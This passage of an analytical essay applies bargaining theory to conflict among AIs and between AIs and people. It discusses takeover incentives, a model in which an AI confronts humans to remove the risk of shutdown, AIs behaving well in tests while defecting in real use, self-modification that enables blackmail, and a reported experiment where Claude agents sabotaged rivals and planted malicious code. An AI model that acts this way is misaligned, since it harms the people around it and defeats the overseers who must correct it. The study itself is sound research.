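In the last row, each side would need more than it could win by a surprise attack, and the two amounts add up to 110. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages are more likely to narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make other obstacles harder to overcome. Fear and suspicion can also start fights, though neither side in this example misjudges what the other wants.

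A change in the balance of power creates another commitment problem. Suppose the prize is worth 100 a year for two years, and whoever wins a war keeps it from then on. A is growing stronger and would win with probability 0.2 this year and 0.7 next year. A war still reduces each side's payoff by 10.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If it waits, A could give it the whole 100 this year. But next year fighting will be worth 60 to A, so B can't expect to keep more than 40. Waiting is therefore worth at most 140, and B attacks. Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave A between 30 and 50 over the two years. To make that deal, A would have to promise to accept no more than 50 next year, when it could get 60 by fighting.

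B attacks because it would have to accept much worse terms once A was stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. Fearon suggests that a rising state might avoid the war by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. Rapid progress in AI could make this problem more common, since a company or an AI whose rival is about to build a much stronger system would be in B's position. Limits on the new system might then benefit even its owner, if the rival could check that they were in place.

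### Goods that cannot be divided

Some prizes can't be split. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain, and there could be only one king. If A gets an indivisible prize, B gets nothing and would rather fight for an expected 20, and if B gets it, A would rather fight for an expected 60.

Fearon found this the least convincing explanation for war. One side can buy the other out, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France. In the example, A could take the prize and pay B 30. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to divide up construction contracts.

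But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing and is tempted to fight, since fighting is still worth 60 to it. B is similarly tempted if it loses. An indivisible prize therefore leads to war mainly when the sides can't bind themselves to accept the result, so indivisibility is largely another commitment problem.

### Whether advanced AI would escape these problems

Researchers who study conflict between AI systems divide the question into two parts. If advanced AIs fight each other at great cost to people, at least one of these must be true:

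- Fighting isn't costly to the AIs themselves, in the sense that there is no outcome they would all prefer to it.
- The AIs would prefer to avoid the fight, but being able to fight doesn't bring the ability to avoid fighting.

The first could be true of AIs that like conflict. Suppose A and B are hostile, so each subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. In the original example, A then prefers a split to war only if it gets at least 66.7, and B accepts only if A gets at most 73.3. The range of splits that both prefer to war shrinks from 20 to less than 7. If each subtracts all of the other's payoff, the game is constant-sum and the range disappears. A strong taste for gambling can also close the range, as in the example where half the prize was worth only a quarter as much as the whole. Better communication doesn't help agents that would rather fight, so people have to prevent this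 cause when they choose or train an AI's goals.

The second possibility covers private information and commitment problems, which AIs could avoid if they were good enough at proving what they know and binding themselves to their promises. But when several AIs are becoming powerful at the same time, it may be dangerous for one to open itself to inspection or adopt new ways of binding itself, because rivals could take advantage. There may also be basic limits on what one computer program can work out about another.

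Even honest agents that keep their word can fail to coordinate. In the original example, A might insist on 75 and B on 30. Both demands are within the bargaining range, but they add up to 105. This could also happen between AIs that faithfully serve their owners. If developers gave an AI a poor way of bargaining and couldn't change it later, the AI might get into a fight that its owner would never have chosen.

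The opposing hypothesis is that very capable AIs will be extremely good at cooperating. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can. Unlike people, AIs might be able to show their exact intentions by sharing their source code, rewrite their own goals to match a compromise, or jointly build a successor that pursues that compromise. Whether they would escape Fearon's problems depends largely on how well these methods work.

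### Programs that read each other

Two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate if each sends a computer program to play for it and the programs can read each other. The payoffs here are the ones used earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one defects. Suppose both players send this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

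Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who sends a different program can now get at most 1, rather than 4, because the other program will defect. Neither player gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which researchers call a program equilibrium. The promise to cooperate is credible because it is conditional and the other player can check the condition before play starts. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), this solution dates back to 1984, and researchers have rediscovered it several times.

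Cooperation that depends on identical code is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even a comment to one copy makes the programs defect against each other. Two AIs built by different companies would never have identical code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) instead describes programs that look for a mathematical proof about what the other program will do. They can cooperate with programs written differently, and they never cooperate with one that defects.

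One such program is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two copies of DupocBot will cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the theorem's condition is met.

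A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating with some small probability without running the simulation. If that probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations is about 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates, and each one before it copies that choice. However, a program that always defects can exploit this one 5 percent of the time. With three players, each simulation may start two more, and the number of simulations can grow without limit.

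*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that proofs have limits too. It describes a program that cooperates with everyone except one particular program, which it checks for by searching for a proof. It would cooperate with DupocBot because the search finds nothing. To confirm this, DupocBot would have to prove, within its own limit, that a search of the same length fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof can be short enough. If it can't, DupocBot defects against a program that is cooperating with it. That would be a small example of the computational barrier, because DupocBot couldn't predict what the other program will do even though both are completely open.

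Agents that can read each other's programs can cooperate, but they won't necessarily do so, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation. When programs got only partial information about each other, cooperation generally increased with the amount of information.

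Cooperation also depends on what kind of information the players have about each other. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an AI's behaviour may therefore be a poor substitute for reading its code, because an AI that can tell tests from real situations can cooperate in every test and defect in real situations.

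Language models can already write and interpret such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right up to 88 percent of the time. Other agents then wrote programs to play against each other, and each could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

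Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types of agent would become more common if more successful types spread. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that maximised their own score replaced both. This is some evidence that readable programs make cooperation workable, but not that cooperation always wins.

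These programs are much easier to read than the AIs that wrote them. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and a rival can't read the model's plans directly from them. The model could use a short, readable program to negotiate for it, but the rival would still need to know that the model wouldn't cheat in some other way. Reading the program solves the commitment problem only if the program controls everything that matters to the deal.

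### Merging instead of trading

Agents could also stop being rivals by merging. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but managers and employees may put their own interests before the company's. Two AIs could merge by creating a third to pursue their joint aims. Dai thinks merging might be much more attractive for AIs than for companies, and one reason could be that the new AI need not have any interests of its own.

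In the original example, A and B could give the whole prize to a successor that spends 70 on A's goal and 30 on B's. This would also solve the problem of the rising power, because A's future strength would belong to the successor and A could not use it to demand better terms.

Designing the successor's goal is difficult. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai noticed that two AIs that follow standard decision theory may be unwilling to merge into a third that also follows it, but willing to merge into one that doesn't. Suppose two equally strong AIs want to use a single object for different purposes. Both might accept a coin toss to decide how it is used. But a merged AI that follows standard decision theory never strictly prefers a toss to the better of its two results, so it could choose one of the purposes without tossing. The AI that wanted the other purpose would then have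 no reason to merge.

Today's AIs also don't have a utility function, an explicit rule that scores every outcome, so they can't average theirs with a rival's. Defenders of the idea reply that AIs may develop one as they improve themselves, or may build a successor without one. Either way, each side has to check that the successor will pursue the compromise, and nobody can yet do this reliably for large neural networks.

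Threats also matter in a merger, because the successor's goal has to give each side at least as much as it could expect from fighting. Suppose A builds a weapon that doesn't improve its chance of winning but raises the damage B would suffer in a war from 10 to 30. Fighting is now worth nothing to B, and the range of possible deals grows from 60–80 to 60–100. A can demand up to 20 more without ever using the weapon. In principle, the two sides could take into account the weapons each might have built and avoid building them. But they would have to agree on what each could have built, and each would have a reason to exaggerate.

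### Commitments that clash and commitments to threats

Being better able to make commitments can cause conflict. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, consider an AI that can change its goals and let others see the change. An AI would normally want to keep its goals, but it has a reason to change them if others would then treat it so much better that the change serves its original goals.

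Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100, and get nothing if they fail. An agent that makes itself hate any share below $80 enough to refuse it will probably get $80, because the other would rather have $20 than nothing. If both agents do this, neither will accept what the other offers, and both get nothing. The same problem arises in Chicken when both drivers throw away their steering wheels. Each agent wants to commit first, so both may commit before finding out what the other has done.

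Readable programs are less helpful here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where DupocBot loses nothing by defecting against a defector because that is the best reply anyway. An agent that refuses an 80 percent demand loses the $20 it would have got by accepting, but accepting rewards agents for making such demands. An agent could commit to refusing before anyone makes the demand, but this works only if others learn of the commitment in time and haven't already made commitments of their own.

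The same ability makes promises and threats credible. In another example from Miller and colleagues, an AI wants someone called Alice to be nice to it. It could promise to reward her if she is nice or threaten to punish her if she is mean, but once she has acted, following through would waste resources without benefiting the AI. If the AI changes its goals so that it hates breaking its word, Alice can believe both the promise and the threat. The AI could use this to become a trustworthy partner or a more effective blackmailer.

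An AI could also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody would bother to threaten it. But it is hard to decide what counts as blackmail. An agent that won't accept less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, while one that asks for $50 does not, and neither does a barista who won't hand over a coffee without payment. An AI that defined blackmail too broadly would turn down deals it should accept, and one that defined it too narrowly would still be open to threats.

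Some agents may not want to be transparent. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroy it if it knows the castle is weak, and only raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell. Suppose the AI loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows the AI cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and the AI loses 50 on average. If everyone knows the AI can lie, the attacker never believes it and the AI always loses 20, so being able to prove its honesty would make it worse off.

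Merged goals can also be unstable. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks, which form an alliance by agreeing to value both equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. Peace would produce so many more thumbtacks than war that the two allies accept, and the AI that originally wanted only paperclips ends up trying to get rid of paperclips.

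The AI could have protected itself by refusing in advance any later change that was bad for its original goal. But its partner would trust it less if that goal still limited its new ones. The partner would also have to worry that the AI had only pretended to change its goals, or had hidden code to restore the old one later. Miller and colleagues expect AIs to look for such code in themselves too, because an AI that has sincerely changed its goals would not want to change back.

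## Whether a much stronger agent has reason to spare or trade with a weaker one

In most of the bargaining examples so far, each side could do enough damage to make the other prefer a sizable concession to a fight. Suppose instead that A would win with probability 0.98 and lose only 1 by fighting. A fight is then worth 0.98 × 100 − 1 = 97 to A. B still loses 10 by fighting, so it can expect 0.02 × 100 − 10 = −8 and would rather give up the whole prize. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to a fight if the deal gives A between 97 and 100. B gets at most 3 from such a deal, and gets nothing if A can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand. If B needs 5 to survive, A won't accept any deal that lets B survive.

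B can hope for at most its chance of winning multiplied by the prize, plus whatever A would lose by fighting. If B could raise A's losses from 1 to 20, A would settle for 78, leaving up to 22 for B. The damage B itself would suffer doesn't improve its terms.

A very strong agent may also have more reason to seek power. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, no position is better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose a successful takeover gives an agent its best outcome, worth 1, and a failed attempt gives it its worst, worth 0. If it can expect 0.4 by leaving others alone, it does better to attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 40 percent. If it can expect 0.9 by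 leaving them alone, it needs a chance above 90 percent, so a 98 percent chance is enough in both cases.

In a world with many powerful actors, like today's, even the strongest individuals have no such chance. Seeking more power is risky and can mean losing other things an agent wants, such as a quiet life. Tarsney thinks that knowing power is useful may then be little help in predicting what agents will do. By the same reasoning, a weaker party might protect itself by making peace more valuable to the stronger one, for example by having something to sell.

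### Trade between unequal partners

Someone who is worse at everything can still be a useful trading partner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
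|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

When they trade, Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Freedonia is faster at making both, but in the time it takes to make one hot dog it could make 2.25 buns. Sylvania gives up only 1.5 buns for each hot dog, so both countries gain by trading one hot dog for two buns. Economists say that Sylvania has a comparative advantage in hot dogs because it gives up fewer buns than Freedonia to make each one.

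This shows that trading is better than living apart, but not that it is better than conquest. Freedonia saves one hour by trading. Suppose that Sylvania's land would save Freedonia five hours, and that taking it would use up the equivalent of two. Conquest then saves three hours, which is more than trade does. Trade is better only if conquest uses up more than four hours.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with historical examples. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the inhabitants, but the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. After cars replaced horses, some owners sent their horses to glue factories, because a horse's work was not always worth the price of its hay. The usual arithmetic of comparative advantage rests on the assumption that both partners will continue to exist whatever happens. If a person's work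 is worth 3 to an AI and the energy that keeps the person alive is worth 5, the AI loses 2 by keeping the person as a worker.

### Whether a superintelligence would spare Earth its sunlight

Yudkowsky wrote the essay to answer people who think that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap so that sunlight could reach Earth, it would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it. The stranger couldn't sell him a biscuit for $77 either, even if the biscuit were worth that much to him, because he can buy one for less elsewhere.

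The argument assumes that the AI would want nearly all of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building more ambitious AIs because they would consider an AI content with a small solar panel a failure. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model started the computer and got the file it needed. This is good evidence that training on hard problems makes models persistent, but weaker evidence that they will have goals without limits. He also argues that an AI with a hundred goals would want nearly all of the energy if just one of those goals could always use a little more. That is more convincing, although a goal can benefit from more energy and still matter less to the AI than leaving people alone.

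Readers of the essay replied that Arnault does give money away. One put his gifts to charity at about $100 million, which is more than a million times $77. By analogy, an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them, and MIRI estimates in its essay that 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, could keep every human body running. Yudkowsky answered that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and that an AI would have countless causes to choose from. But people already exist, so an AI in that position would have to decide what to do with them, whereas it could ignore most other causes.

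Sparing Earth might also require more of the AI than giving up the sunlight. The collectors would give off heat, some of which would warm Earth, and the AI would have to leave the planet's metals in the ground. Slight concern for people is enough only if it outweighs all these disadvantages. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the same condition for an agent that cares a little about a region whose resources it could use elsewhere.

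Another reader objected that Yudkowsky had not shown that killing people would be worth the trouble. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but has so little to gain that even a small downside would make invasion a bad idea. Defenders of the essay answered that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone before anyone could resist, which would leave almost no downside, so even a tiny gain would be reason enough. The remaining downside might come from other AIs, which could refuse to deal with one that had destroyed its makers. That would protect people only if the other AIs were strong enough to matter and regarded the killing as a sign of how the AI would treat them.

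Much therefore depends on how large the gap in power becomes. In a 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed that a single-minded AI would give up something by leaving people alive. But he saw no reason to expect AIs to gain abilities very quickly or to get far ahead of everyone else, and said he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and AI has advanced even faster in other fields, so his doubts about speed now look mistaken. His doubts about a large gap remain more plausible, because rapid progress by many competing AIs need not put any one of them in A's position, though it could still put people in B's.

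### Giving AIs the right to own and trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law so that peace is worth more to both sides. They consider AIs of roughly human ability, which would have some chance of defeating humanity but no certainty. By law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the company dislikes the AI's goals, it can delete or retrain the AI, with the support of the police and courts. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and people who understand this have a reason to attack before it does.

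Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma that the two sides play once. Each gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. An attack means an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, since anything less would invite revenge. They accept that the situation might instead resemble Chicken or a Stag Hunt, but they use the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

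Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects the worst, but a law against deleting AIs might. Suppose people still exploit an AI's work under such a law, but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 by obeying, and they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But the result is fragile. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 rather than 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to share with the AI, and giving it the 1,000 it could get by fighting would leave them with 2,999. They would then do better to stop exploiting it, and once they stopped, it would do better to attack. The AI might also doubt that people would keep honouring a right that only burdened them.

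Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, since these rights would benefit both sides. A contract not to attack would be useless, because the loser would have no court left to complain to. But courts could enforce smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. Each trade in the model is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have got by attacking.

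This calculation treats a trade far in the future as worth as much as one today. If the agents discount future trades, having more of them can make up for the discounting only if the agents are very patient, although Salib and Goldstein say that it generally would. With a discount factor of δ from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − δ). This is 30,000 when δ is 0.9999, but only 3,000 when δ is 0.999, so in that case no number of trades would be worth as much as an attack. Trade can be worth more than an attack only if δ is above 0.9994. Bigger trades would lower this threshold, and more frequent ones would make it easier to meet.

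Peace also depends on how much trade is still to come. An AI that expected only 1,000 more trades could gain 3,000 by continuing to trade and 5,000 by attacking. People who saw this coming might attack while they still had a chance, as B did when A was growing stronger. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires a series of trades with no known end, and that trade in existing resources stops once each side has what it values most. After that, trade continues only if people can do work that AIs will pay for.

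### When AIs no longer need people

Comparative advantage might keep human work valuable for a long time. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays Betty $300 to do it, although Betty takes twice as long, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. An AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to be short of time in the same way, but it might be short of computer chips. An AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might then trade with people for server maintenance rather than use its chips to control repair robots. In return, it could give them something that took it few resources to produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

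This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. If it is short of energy, Salib and Goldstein agree that it would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. A shortage of chips is less dangerous to people, because they don't need chips to survive. But making more chips takes energy, land and materials, so an AI that is short of chips has a reason to want those too. People also use these resources, so they could become a burden to the AI even if the shortage of chips first made them useful.

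Rights could also help an AI become strong enough to win a conflict, since it might trade peacefully until it had enough property to take the rest by force. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines can deter it, whereas an AI that expects to be deleted anyway has no reason to obey the law. They would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because each of these could upset the balance of power or make that balance harder to judge. These limits could help as long as people could enforce them. Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, and A in the example above is close to being such an AI.

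One suggested way to deter conquest after people have little left to sell is a system that would automatically destroy resources AIs value if an AI took over. The stronger side would then lose more from a fight, which is what improved B's terms earlier. But an accident could set the system off, and it would not deter an AI that knew how to disable it.

Trade seems to make people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had goods, money or labour that others wanted, so the results are better evidence for the period when AIs need human partners than for the period after they stop needing them.

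Even in that period, the proposal doesn't guarantee peace. Once long-run trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, the game is a Stag Hunt, so an agent that expects an attack still does best to attack. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would itself signal that people intended to cooperate.

### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference in nature

Some people are reassured by how powerful animals treat weaker ones. Creatures with different aims rarely fight until one kind has wiped out the other. More often they settle into mutualism, in which both benefit, or they avoid or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys make it easier to catch rodents. People could exterminate many species of bee but need them to pollinate crops. Swimmers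 usually swim away from jellyfish, and people rarely think about plankton.

A reader of Caplan's exchange with Yudkowsky quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expected very smart AIs to be interested mainly in other very smart AIs, as people are mainly interested in other people. He added that people are much smarter than ants but don't try to wipe them out, apart from the few that invade our homes.

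These examples show that a large difference in ability doesn't by itself lead to extermination, but they are less useful for estimating how often it would. Most pairs of species have little to do with each other, so counting them all makes peace look common. That reason for peace may not apply to AIs and people, who would use the same land and power stations. Species that live in places people want to use are a closer comparison. Farmers and loggers have destroyed many rainforest species without any hostility toward them, and builders don't check a site for ants. The examples also include only species that have survived so far.

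The optimists reply that greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier, as well as extermination, so it shouldn't change how likely each is. But it need not make them easier by the same amount. Suppose that avoiding a weaker species takes 10 units of effort and exterminating it takes 100. If better technology cuts these to 5 and 1, extermination becomes the better choice. With different numbers, the technology could just as easily favour avoidance. Avoiding people would also deprive the AI of any resources it had to leave to them, for as long as they lived.

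The ability to communicate is a better reason for hope. Ants could do useful jobs for us in narrow spaces, but we can't explain the jobs to them or agree on terms. People and AIs can already talk to each other, so they should miss fewer opportunities to trade. But people may not like the terms. A pet cat is probably better off than a wild one, but humans also find hens useful and keep some of them in small cages.

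### Room to expand off Earth

AIs could avoid conflict with people more easily if they had somewhere else to go. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that studies of such conflict usually treat Earth as the only place where an AI could gain resources. Machines don't need air or a mild climate, and Mars has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and metals. With better robots, an AI might be able to build up its own industry there over decades or centuries. For much of that time it would need precision parts from Earth, so a war with people during that period would cut off supplies it depended on.

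Potapov builds on a model by Saklakov in which people might switch an AI off at any step. The AI can either comply and accept this risk, or confront them once, losing some reward but removing the risk for good. The following table uses a simple version of the model with invented numbers. The AI gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays on, and its discount factor is 0.99, so running forever is worth 100.

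| Stage | Chance of shutdown per step | Cost of confrontation | Value of complying | Value of confronting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on Earth | 1% | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Partly independent | 0.1% | 20 | 91 | 80 |
| Nearly independent | 0.1% | 5 | 91 | 95 |

At first the AI complies because it would lose too much in a confrontation. As it moves its equipment off Earth, people become less able to switch it off, so it has less to gain from confronting them, which is the effect Potapov describes. But this independence also reduces what the AI would lose, and in the last row the loss is small enough to accept in order to remove even a small risk. The AI would have no such reason if the risk were zero. Peace therefore depends on whether the risk from people disappears before the losses from fighting them do.

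People would have to allow all this. An AI building a base beyond their reach is gaining power, and they might prefer to stop it while they can still switch it off. Potapov recognises that people may be unable to promise lasting cooperation, and that the AI may be unable to prove that it won't exploit them later. But if both sides expect cooperation during the early stage, people have less reason to act first and more time to study and correct the AI.

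The model also leaves out what the AI could gain by taking Earth's resources. Potapov asks why an advanced machine would need Earth in the long run when far more energy and material are available elsewhere. Yudkowsky's reply about sunlight also applies here, because an agent can do slightly better with something it doesn't need. Potapov accepts that the option to leave does not determine how an independent AI would treat people, which would depend on its goals and on the institutions people had built by then.

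## How fear and misread intentions start fights

An agent that fears its neighbour is about to attack may attack first, even if it would rather leave the neighbour in peace. It doesn't have to be greedy, or much stronger than the neighbour, to do this.

The Stag Hunt models this well because fear is the only reason to defect in it. Here, cooperating means leaving the other agent alone, and defecting means attacking it. With the earlier payoffs, in which mutual peace is worth 4 to each agent, staying peaceful is the better choice as long as the other agent's chance of attacking, d, is below one half.

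The agent loses 1 point by attacking a peaceful neighbour and saves 1 point by attacking a hostile one, so on average it does better by attacking whenever the neighbour is more likely to be hostile than peaceful.

### The advantage of striking first

A surprise attack often does more damage than one the victim expects. Suppose that surprise adds a points to the attacker's score and subtracts a points from the victim's. If both attack at once, neither surprises the other, and each still gets 1. Staying peaceful is now better only when d is below (1 − a) / 2.

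| Advantage of surprise (a) | Attacking a peaceful agent | Being attacked while peaceful | Attacking is better when the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | −0.8 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0% |

In the third row, both agents still prefer peace to a successful attack, but a 15 percent suspicion is enough to make either one strike. If a is larger than 1, greed also becomes a reason to attack, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

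Fearon found that an advantage from attacking first narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, even when they know each other's aims. When they don't, the advantage also lowers the amount of suspicion needed to start a war.

This advantage could be large for software agents, because an agent that can delete another or lock it out in a moment leaves its victim no time to respond. An agent whose backup is out of its rival's reach loses less from a surprise attack, so it can be more trusting, and its rival has less to gain from attacking.

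### Doubts about doubts

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he fears that the householder will shoot. The householder knows this, so he has a reason to shoot before the burglar does.

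How much doubt each side tolerates determines whether such doubts grow until someone attacks. Suppose agents meet in pairs, and none can tell how nervous the other is. One agent in ten always attacks. Another tenth attack if they think the chance of being attacked is at least 10 percent, another tenth if they think it is at least 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent.

The agents that always attack make the chance of an attack 10 percent, which is enough to make the second group attack. That raises the chance to 20 percent, so the third group attacks too. This continues until every agent attacks, even though nine in ten would have kept the peace with a partner they trusted. Each agent can work through the whole chain of reasoning before anyone has done anything.

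The chain can also be easy to break. If the second group attacks only when the risk of being attacked is at least 15 percent, it stays peaceful, so all the later groups do too, and the risk stays at 10 percent. But if a new weapon makes surprise attacks more valuable and lowers the second group's threshold to 9 percent, the chain runs to the end again. A small change in technology can greatly change how many agents fight.

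*Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, models two players who decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly all types of player most want neither side to arm, but will arm if they expect the other to. Each player also has a small chance of being a type that always arms. Baliga and Sjöström proved that, under certain conditions, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium.

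They also found that talking can help. If the types that always arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the players exchange messages first and an arms race almost never happens, even though the messages themselves don't change anyone's payoffs. The simple Stag Hunt would lead one to expect less from talking. In that game, an agent that plans to attack gets 3 if its victim is peaceful and only 1 if the victim fights back, so it wants to be thought peaceful, just as a peaceful agent does. Since both would announce good intentions, the announcement doesn't show which kind of agent is making it.

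### When fear looks like hostility

Agents usually judge each other by their actions, and a frightened agent may act the same way as a hostile one. Suppose 10 percent of agents are hostile and all of them arm themselves, and half of the peaceful agents also arm out of fear. The chance that an armed stranger is hostile is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18 percent. If only hostile agents are likely to attack, that risk is small enough to leave the stranger alone in the basic Stag Hunt.

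An agent that underestimates how often peaceful agents arm will overestimate the chance that an armed agent is hostile. If it thinks only 5 percent of peaceful agents arm, it calculates that chance as 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69 percent, and attacks. An agent can easily make this mistake if it knows it is harmless and can't see why anyone would arm against it.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, traces this idea to the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis argued that leaders' biases distort how they interpret an adversary's intentions, often producing a spiral of hostility from harmless beginnings. Two sides can enter such a spiral by responding to what they see without noticing how their responses look to each other, even if neither lies or has bad motives.

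### A turf war between copies of one model

In August 2026, Anthropic described AI agents making a similar mistake. Each run of its experiment began with three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine held the back end of an application (the part that users don't see), written in the programming language Python. Each agent had instructions to rewrite this back end in a different language from the other two, and at the start none of them knew about the others.

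The experimenters did 120 four-hour runs for each model. All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing their work on purpose. They began to sabotage one another while protecting their own changes, and the sabotage became more aggressive as the runs went on. Agents disabled others' accounts, repeatedly shut down others' programs, and planted harmful code that copied itself or looked like the work of another agent.

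Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents gave up and refused to escalate further.
- Truce: all the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the dispute in some other way.
- Not settled: the agents were still in conflict when time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in force or, in dozens of cases, without a settlement. The newer models, Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, also settled faster, mostly within two hours.

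The 98 percent figure describes only how the runs ended. In some of them, one Mythos 5 agent first won by force, then undid its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that its Mythos models are not simply better at avoiding conflict, because they often lock other agents out before they resolve the dispute. A more skilled agent can lock others out or resolve a dispute more quickly.

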